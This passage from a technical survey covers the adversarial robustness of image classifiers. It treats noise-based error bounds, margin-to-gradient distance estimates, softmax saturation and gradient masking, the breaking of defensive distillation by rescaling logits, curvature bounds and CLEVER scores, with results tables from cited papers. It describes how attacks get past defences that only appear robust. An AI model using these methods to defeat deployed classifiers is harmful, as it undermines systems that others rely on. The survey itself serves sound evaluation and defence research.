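With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × 388, or about 39, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

Much lower error rates hardly change this, because the tail of a Gaussian falls off so quickly. At the same noise level, one error in a million draws would correspond to a boundary 0.48 away, and one in a billion to a boundary 0.60 away. A network could therefore make hardly any errors in a billion noisy draws and still have an adversarial example at a small fraction of the noise's length.

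Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks fit the formula, using several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

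The estimate can be rough for a single image. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when noise of 0.08 was added. From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest image with that label is 0.246 away, but an attack aimed at the label succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues derive a bound for the noisy copies themselves that requires no assumption about the boundary's shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction μ below one half of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within −sΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the most robust shape for a given error rate. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) similarly relates error rates to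 distances for a synthetic data set.

The bound does not apply to the original image, which can be far from every error even if its noisy copies are close to one. Ford and colleagues found this in an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, which had become more robust to small perturbations but classified noisy images no better. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is not close to flat.

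Noise tests can help expose false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing of images, that had appeared to work only because of gradient masking. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Poor accuracy under noise is therefore a warning sign, though good accuracy under noise doesn't establish worst-case robustness.

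### Classifiers that look stable under random sampling

Someone might hope to find adversarial examples by trying enough random perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that this is hopeless near a flat boundary in high dimensions. If the boundary is at distance r and the perturbations come uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

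½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and a ball whose radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

Their simplest model of a whole classification task has two classes, each spread over a ball of radius 1, with the balls' centres 2r apart. The classifier is the flat boundary halfway between the centres. When r is 0.05, the balls would overlap almost completely in two or three dimensions, making the task nearly impossible. But in 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies within a few hundredths of any flat slice through its centre.

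If the points are spread uniformly, the classifier gets fewer than two in a million wrong. All but about two in a million are within 0.1 of the boundary, so a small, chosen perturbation can change their class. But a random perturbation of length 0.5, ten times the typical distance to the boundary, causes an error only about four times in a million.

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples come from large Jacobian norms. Sutton and colleagues contrast that explanation with this model. The model's score can be the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Its points are still vulnerable because their scores are only about 0.05 from zero.

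Random tests miss the vulnerability because there is a gap between the classes. In a variant of the model with no gap, each class fills half a ball and the two flat faces touch. Most points then lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, and a random perturbation of fixed length typically moves a point about that far towards or away from it. The chance that a random perturbation causes an error therefore no longer vanishes as the dimension d grows.

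Sutton and colleagues trained networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), one network per pair. They then attacked each image by moving it along the loss gradient until the prediction changed. For each image on which this worked, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls 2, 5 and 10 times as large as the successful attack. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. The last three columns show the percentage of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations caused an error.

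| Data set | Accuracy | Images open to attack | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB pairs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

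Random perturbations twice as large as a successful attack almost never caused an error, which supports the main claim. Random perturbations ten times as large as the attack caused errors least often on ImageNet, which has by far the most input coordinates.

The numbers do not fit the flat-boundary bound. For CIFAR-10, 2,000 draws from the largest ball should include an error for at most about one image in 5,000, but they included one for 40.6% of images. Much of the difference is probably because the attack tries only one direction per image, so it can overestimate the distance to the boundary. If it overestimated every distance by 60%, a flat boundary would produce errors for about 41% of images. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

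Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods that look for adversarial weaknesses by sampling need an impractical number of samples. This objection to using noise to search for errors does not rule out randomised smoothing, which uses noise to build a different classifier with its own guarantee.

### Whether training with noise helps

If noise and worst-case perturbations meet the same boundary, training with noise should push that boundary away from the data. The evidence is mixed.

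Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise of up to 0.4 per coordinate increased the average distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training increased this distance more, but noise training improved accuracy on noisy inputs more.

Sutton and colleagues found that training with random noise gave almost no protection against attacks on CIFAR-10. When classifying aeroplanes against cars, training with uniform noise of up to 0.1 per coordinate reduced the share of test images open to attack from 86.9% to 85.6%. Across the nine pairs of classes they reported, the average length of a successful attack was smaller after this training than without it. Larger noise removed some of the smallest attacks but also lowered accuracy.

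Kindermans and Staats (2022) report the most favourable result in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They built an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes and could approximate training on unlimited data. Restricting adversarial examples to the kind of image the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect without that restriction. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult.

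The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. By their formula, a network that makes so many errors in noise has boundaries close to many test images. Unlimited training data would remove the gap between training and test accuracy, although real photographs are also more varied than the data in an artificial task.

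### Sensitivity concentrated in a few coordinates

Some attackers can change only a few input coordinates, such as the readings of two or three sensors. If an attacker can change k coordinates by up to ε each, the largest first-order change in one output is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute derivatives. That sum depends on how the sensitivity is spread over the coordinates, which the gradient's ℓ2 norm does not measure.

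Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied this in neural operators, which are networks that predict a whole physical field from the conditions that produce it. Theirs predict pressure and velocity throughout a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. For each input i, they compute sᵢ, the ℓ2 norm of the Jacobian column that holds the derivatives of all outputs with respect to that input. They define the effective perturbation dimension as

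d_eff = (sum of the sᵢ)² / (sum of the sᵢ²)

This quantity is 1 if the network is sensitive to only one input and 102 if it is equally sensitive to every input. For a network with one output and input gradient g, it equals (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², the square of the ratio between the output change caused by a worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation and the change caused by random noise.

The four networks in the study all had errors between 1.3% and 1.5% on ordinary data. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of test cases in which a search raised the error above 30% by changing 1, 3 or 10 inputs within physical limits. The Frobenius norms are approximate and are calculated from the other two measures.

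| Network | d_eff | Mean sᵢ | Frobenius norm | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 0.0008 | 0.04 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.04 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.04 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |

The Jacobians of S-DeepONet, MIMONet and NOMAD have almost the same Frobenius norm, so small random noise should disturb their outputs by about the same amount. Yet deliberately chosen changes to three inputs succeeded against S-DeepONet in 94.5% of cases and against the other two in less than a quarter. Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded in only 1% of cases.

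The total sensitivity, meaning the sum of the column norms, would also have been misleading. It is about 0.23 for MIMONet and only 0.08 for S-DeepONet, although S-DeepONet was far easier to disrupt by changing a few inputs. Spreading a fixed Frobenius norm over more inputs makes a network harder to disrupt by changing a few of them, but easier to disrupt by changing all of them slightly.

Concentration alone does not determine how much a worst-case perturbation can disrupt a network either. POD-DeepONet, which has almost all of its sensitivity in one input, was the easiest network to disrupt by changing a single input. Changing more inputs added little, because the others have almost no effect. Its output is also a combination of only 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong it can be. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the concentration of the sensitivity and its size.

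## Why the derivative must be compared with the margin

A classifier's prediction depends only on which logit is highest, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, but it multiplies every derivative of the logits by that number. For example, dividing the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 1,000 makes its logit gradients 1,000 times smaller, yet every adversarial example still works. The size of a derivative therefore doesn't measure a classifier's robustness unless we compare it with the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest.

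### The margin-to-gradient ratio

Let m be the margin at an input and g its gradient there. The largest first-order drop in the margin is the perturbation's size times the dual norm of g, so the distance to the decision boundary is approximately

m / (dual norm of g)

For the toy classifier at (0.5, 0.5), dividing the margin by the size of the derivative gives the distances already found, 1/5 = 0.2 in ℓ2 and 1/7 ≈ 0.143 in ℓ∞. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies both the margin and the derivative by 10, so the distances become 10/50 and 10/70, which are unchanged.

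The ratio of margin to gradient norm is also needed to compare inputs to a single network. An input with a margin of 10 and a gradient norm of 20 is about 0.5 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 0.1 and a gradient norm of 1 is about 0.1 from it. The first input has the larger derivative but is about five times as far from the boundary.

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up class. The estimate should subtract each other logit from the predicted logit, divide each difference by the size of its gradient, and take the smallest ratio. For cat against horse, the difference is 3 and its gradient is (3, −2), so the estimated distance to that boundary is 0.83. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which includes a method called FAB that uses the same linear approximation to look for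 the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

For a real network, the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm only estimates the distance to the decision boundary, because the gradient can change along the way. Replacing the gradient norm with a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin gives a guaranteed lower bound on that distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this result.

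### How confidence shrinks the loss gradient

Many studies measure the gradient of the loss instead of the logits, and rescaling affects it differently. With two classes, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its logit minus the other logit. The cross-entropy loss is −log p = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + eᵐ), which equals −(1 − p). By the chain rule,

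loss gradient = −(1 − p) × margin gradient

The factor 1 − p falls almost exponentially as the margin grows. This happens because the softmax saturates at high confidence, so the loss hardly changes with the input even when the logits change a lot.

The table shows the effect of rescaling the toy classifier, with the horse class removed so that the two-class formula applies.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Margin gradient, ℓ2 | 1 − p | Loss gradient, ℓ2 | Distance to boundary |
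| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.498 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.269 | 1.34 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.000045 | 0.0023 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.2 |

Scaling the network's outputs to raise the margin from 1 to 10 makes the margin gradient 10 times larger and the loss gradient about 590 times smaller. The network's decisions stay the same, but it appears more fragile by the first measure and far more robust by the second. The loss gradient is largest at a scale of about 1.3 and shrinks towards zero as the scale moves away from that value in either direction.

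At a scale of 100, a computer may round the loss gradient to zero. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. If a program then computes 1 − p, it gets zero, so the loss gradient is also zero. Computing the wrong class's probability directly avoids this at moderate margins, but not at large ones. At a margin of 100, that probability is too small for a 32-bit number to hold at full precision, and some processors round it to zero. Above a margin of about 104, it always rounds to zero.

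With more than two classes, the loss gradient is the negative of a weighted sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the gradient of a difference, the correct logit minus the wrong class's logit, weighted by the wrong class's probability. The weights add up to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so a high p shrinks this gradient too.

Saturation affects ordinary networks as well as artificially rescaled ones. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from test images to adversarial examples. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along this path, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. The gradient of a loss computed from the softmax output averaged about 0.000001 at the original image and 0.5 at the nearest adversarial example. This supports using logits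 to estimate the distance, since they stayed much closer to linear along the path than the probability did.

### When the logit scale misleads an attack

A small but nonzero gradient does not necessarily stop an attack. The fast gradient sign method and the usual ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the sign of each derivative, which stays the same when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number. These attacks fail when the derivatives round to zero, because zero has no sign.

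Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images against a published CIFAR-10 model, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing the classifier's decisions.

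They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified input, it is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-class toy classifier, this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)) = −1/3, whatever the scale. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy under their version of PGD was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with the new loss. Saturation is probably not the only cause of that difference, because changing the loss also changes the search direction.

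The problem can be harder to notice when training distorts the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found gradient masking in GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives some examples more weight than others. The masking was hard to detect unless the attack rescaled the logits.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of small gradients giving a false impression of robustness. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoning that large gradients make adversarial examples easy to find, so a defence should reduce the gradients.

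Their method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A higher temperature gives more even probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
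4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Defensive distillation appeared to make networks much more robust. Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 images from each data set, trying to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 input values. At a temperature of 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. In a follow-up report, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel found that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

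The original argument for the defence showed that a higher temperature T makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller if the logits stay fixed. But during training, the network learns logits about T times larger so that its predictions are confident after division by T. Returning the temperature to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits, so the softmax saturates. Papernot and colleagues expected the reduced sensitivity to remain after this step because the step changes no weights, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

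Their own confidence figures showed saturation. For CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 20, they reported an average confidence of 81.06%, counting every misclassified image as zero. Accuracy was 81.39%, so average confidence on correctly classified images was about 99.6%. They also used 32-bit arithmetic, in which values below 10⁻⁴⁰ become zero or lose precision.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" correctly defines robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. But it estimates that size with an attack guided by the network's derivatives. When the derivatives vanish, the attack needs more changes or fails, and the paper counts either result as greater robustness.

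Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average in a network distilled at a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. They modified the original attack to divide the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, and made two smaller changes to how it chose pixels. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86%, changing 45 pixels on average. They acknowledged that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

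*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* later used stronger attacks, which succeeded against both kinds of network on every image tested. The table gives the average size of the perturbations these attacks needed across target classes.

| Data set and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
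| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the perturbations were about 80% larger. But even an 80% increase is small compared with the reduction in gradients that Papernot and colleagues had reported, which was a factor of 10³⁰. When Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to an adversarial example.

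They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients, by creating adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and testing them on the distilled one. Nearly all of them fooled it once the ordinary network's target logit exceeded every other logit by 40. A gap of 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network.

Dividing the logits by T made other attacks work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks, and this failure remained unexplained. Rounding to zero therefore does not account for every failed attack.

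### A recent result with the same pattern

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained classifiers at high temperatures without the second network used in defensive distillation. They still set the temperature back to 1 for testing and attacks. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The C&W attack uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on logit differences.

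| Training temperature | No attack | 20-step PGD | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to how high temperatures arrange the classes. An image's internal representation is about equally far from every wrong class, so an attack with no particular target has no clear direction to follow. They acknowledge that the networks are not robust to attacks aimed at a chosen class.

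Saturation is a simpler explanation, though it was not tested by dividing the logits during the attack. Suppose training produces a typical margin of 7 after division by the temperature. Without that division at test time, the margin becomes 70 for a training temperature of 10 and 210 for a temperature of 30. Only the second exceeds 104, the margin above which the wrong class's probability always rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. That could explain why accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% to 91.09% between the two temperatures.

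The C&W results do not establish robustness either. On the network trained at a temperature of 1, C&W left 19.19% accuracy while PGD reduced it to zero, so C&W failed to find adversarial examples that existed. Accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, also barely changed, rising from 72.53% at a temperature of 1 to 73.08% at 100.

### Small gradients at the inputs that survive a weak attack

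Saturation may also distort comparisons between inputs to one ordinary network. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a standard ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It classified 76.35% of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.25% under a ten-step PGD attack and to zero under AutoAttack.

The loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.030 on the images where PGD failed and 3,021 on the rest. By this measure, the network was about 100,000 times less sensitive on the images where PGD failed, yet AutoAttack succeeded on all of them.

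Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the gradient is much smaller when the attack fails, and present this as part of the evidence linking small gradients to robustness. Attributing the difference to saturation is an inference they do not make, but the size of the gap makes it plausible. At a margin of 12, 1 − p is about 0.000006, so high confidence alone could make the loss gradient this small even if the logits were as steep as elsewhere.

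The margins of the surviving images would help settle the question, but the study does not report them. An average of 0.030 also does not show how many of the gradients were exactly zero, which matters because PGD can still follow the sign of a derivative that is very small but not zero.

The published averages are consistent with each other only if the group with large gradients includes the images that the network misclassified before any attack. For those images p is low, so the factor 1 − p barely shrinks the loss gradient. Part of the gap between the groups therefore probably reflects the difference between confident correct answers and wrong ones, rather than between robust and fragile inputs.

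### Rescaling after training and constraining during training

Temperature has a legitimate use in calibration, which means making a network's confidence match how often it is right. In temperature scaling, engineers choose a single T after training and divide all the logits by it. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that this divides both the margin and the network's Lipschitz constant L by T, so the certified ℓ2 radius, margin/(√2 L), does not change.

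Limiting L during training, by contrast, changes the function the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different limits on L. The table shows their accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and the share of images they classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.141. The last column shows the margin needed for that certificate, calculated from the formula.

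| Limit on L | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified | Margin needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% | 6.4 |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% | 25.6 |

The limit on L matters partly because the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are nearly zero at a margin of 10, so training does little to increase the margin further. That margin certifies a radius of only 0.055 with L = 128, but 1.77 with L = 4. With the smaller L, the network can therefore reach the same loss only if its decision boundary is at least 1.77 from the data.

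The network with the smallest Lipschitz constant, L = 1, was less robust overall than the one with L = 4. About 89% of the images it classified correctly had the required certificate, compared with 79% for L = 4, but the tighter limit reduced its accuracy so much that it certified fewer images in total.

The LiST method sets its limit on L by calibration. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on separate images, then divides the limit by that temperature. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, so its limit falls. On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01 or 10.

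The same experiments show that rescaling a network after training cannot replace the constraint. Multiplying the logits of the network trained with L = 1 by about 1.85 calibrated it best but left its certified radii unchanged. Among networks trained with different fixed limits, the best calibrated had L near 32. LiST's calibrated network reached 86.59% accuracy and 43.29% under AutoAttack, so it was more accurate but less robust than the one with L = 4.

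## When the derivative at a point misrepresents the function nearby

The ratio of the margin to its gradient norm can badly overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, because a network that is nearly flat at an input can be steep a short distance away.

### How curvature limits the guaranteed distance

Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Let K be the largest spectral norm of the margin's Hessian in the region around the input. The spectral norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, so a step of length t changes the gradient by at most Kt. The slope therefore starts at no more than ‖g‖ and can steepen by at most Kt. Adding up the slope over a step of length ε gives

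change in margin ≤ ‖g‖ε + ½Kε²

The prediction cannot change until this reaches the margin m, so it is safe up to the distance

ε = (√(‖g‖² + 2Km) − ‖g‖) / K

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for networks with smooth activations. The table shows its values for a margin of 1.

| Curvature bound K | Guaranteed distance, gradient 1 | Guaranteed distance, gradient 0.1 |
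| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

If a linear function equals 1 at an input, reducing the size of its gradient from 1 to 0.1 increases the distance to zero, which is the safe distance, from 1 to 10. The same reduction lengthens the guaranteed distance by only 9% when the curvature can be as high as 50. In the worst case, the linear estimate of 10 is then about 50 times too large. The function 1 − 0.1x − 25x² is an example of this worst case, since it has a slope of −0.1 at x = 0 and reaches zero at x = 0.198.

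The linear estimate is accurate only if 2Km is much smaller than ‖g‖². A smaller gradient means that less curvature is enough to make the estimate inaccurate, so the estimate is most unreliable for the inputs whose small gradients make them look most robust.

### Curvature measured in trained networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, state a similar bound in terms of normalised curvature, which is the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. If C is its largest value over all inputs, a perturbation of length ε changes the output by at most

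ε‖g‖ × (1 + εC e^(εC))

The exponential appears because a limit on relative curvature still lets the gradient grow at a rate proportional to its size. The bound is of little use if C is large. At the top of a smooth peak the ratio is infinite, since the gradient there is zero and the Hessian is not. Srinivas and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio finite.

They conclude that small gradients are not sufficient for robustness and that low curvature is necessary. Their proposition supports only the first claim. An upper bound on the change shows that a small gradient and low curvature together are sufficient, but low curvature isn't necessary, because a function can also curve in a harmless direction, away from the boundary.

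Their measurements give some idea of how much curvature matters in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks in several ways on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and ordinary accuracy was between 76% and 78% in each case. The derivatives are of the loss, averaged over test images. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD with ℓ2 limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 |
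| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| curvature penalty (CURE) | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

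Reducing curvature without reducing the gradient hardly helped. Once a penalty had made the gradient small, reducing curvature as well added 2.3 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 4.6 at ε = 0.2. Curvature should matter more for larger perturbations because the curvature term grows with ε².

One pair of networks doesn't fit Srinivas and colleagues' prediction that, of two models with equally small gradients, the one with lower curvature will be more robust. The networks trained with the gradient penalty and with CURE had the same average gradient norm, but the CURE network had more curvature and still did slightly better under attack at both limits. The gap is at most one point and could easily come from a difference in margins, which the study did not compare.

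The same study found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. Srinivas and colleagues do not explain this, but softmax saturation would. With two classes, the loss gradient is −(1 − p) times the margin gradient, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class, and every term of the Hessian also contains a factor of 1 − p. That factor is tiny on training images that the network has learned to classify with high confidence, so both norms are small there. Normalised curvature divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, which cancels the factor.

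The normalised curvature of the loss doesn't measure only the network's nonlinearity. In the two-class toy classifier, the logits are exactly linear, but the loss has a normalised curvature of p times the margin's gradient norm, or 0.73 × 5 ≈ 3.7.

Less curvature inside a network is not always better. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the maximum second derivative of the activation function in adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy was highest when this value was between 4 and 10. They attribute the lower accuracy below 4 to networks too inflexible for the task. They explain the lower accuracy above 10 by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs, so the result is only indirectly relevant to whether a network is nearly linear around an image. They trained only one network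 per setting.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network's logits have no curvature in the usual sense. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and all the change in slope happens at the kinks between linear regions. A one-dimensional margin shows the danger:

1 − 0.1x − 100 × max(0, x − 0.05)

At x = 0 the gradient has size 0.1 and the Hessian is zero, which suggests that x can move a distance of 10 before the margin reaches zero. But the function becomes about a thousand times steeper after a kink at 0.05, and the margin reaches zero at 0.06.

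Finlay and Oberman (2019) warn in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that the loss of a ReLU network can rise steeply after a very small perturbation even where the local gradient is small. Attacks that follow the gradient may then miss the steep part and make the network look robust.

They replace the curvature bound with a quantity that also covers kinks. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation after a step of size ε, starting from any input. They use minus the margin as the loss, so the network is right when it is negative. The prediction is then safe up to ε if

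margin − ω(ε) ≥ ε × (dual norm of the gradient)

They conclude from this that a large margin, a small gradient and a small ω together suffice for robustness. They also derive a simpler guarantee, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L, which doesn't depend on the local gradient.

The new bound isn't always tighter than the Lipschitz bound. For the function with a kink, a step that starts just before x = 0.05 exceeds the linear prediction by 100ε, so ω(ε) = 100ε. The condition then guarantees a distance of about 0.01. The Lipschitz constant, 100.1, gives the same answer, and the true distance is six times as large. Using the local gradient doesn't improve the bound here because ω covers the steepest kink anywhere, however far it is from the input.

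Nobody can compute ω or L exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate both from samples and call the estimates a heuristic measure of robustness.

### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope by sampling

If the gradient at one point is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to measure it at many points nearby. Weng and colleagues built a robustness score on this idea and called it CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". It estimates the distance guaranteed by a local Lipschitz constant, in five steps:

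1. Choose another class and take the predicted logit minus that class's logit.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the dual norm of this difference's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the steepest slope in the ball.
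5. Divide the logit difference at the input by that estimate. The score is the result or the ball's radius, whichever is smaller.

To get a score against every possible error, they repeat the procedure for each other class and take the lowest result.

The fourth step relies on a theorem from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws converges to a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. Weng and colleagues tested the reverse Weibull fit and failed to reject it for nearly every image. But a good fit describes only the sampled gradients, so it cannot reveal a steep region that no sample entered.

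Random sampling easily misses such regions because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so fewer than one in a trillion uniform draws from a ball of radius 5 around it would land within 4.95 of the image. The Carlini and Wagner attack changed the predicted class of CIFAR-10 images with an average perturbation of 0.195. CLEVER therefore estimates the slope close to an image from gradients at points about 25 times as far away as known adversarial examples.

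Weng and colleagues intended the score to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the average score was usually below the average distance that attacks found. The table compares average ℓ2 scores with the average length of successful attacks on the same images, aimed at the same classes.

| Network | Target class | Attack distance | CLEVER score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
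| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | runner-up | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | runner-up | 0.188 | 0.123 |
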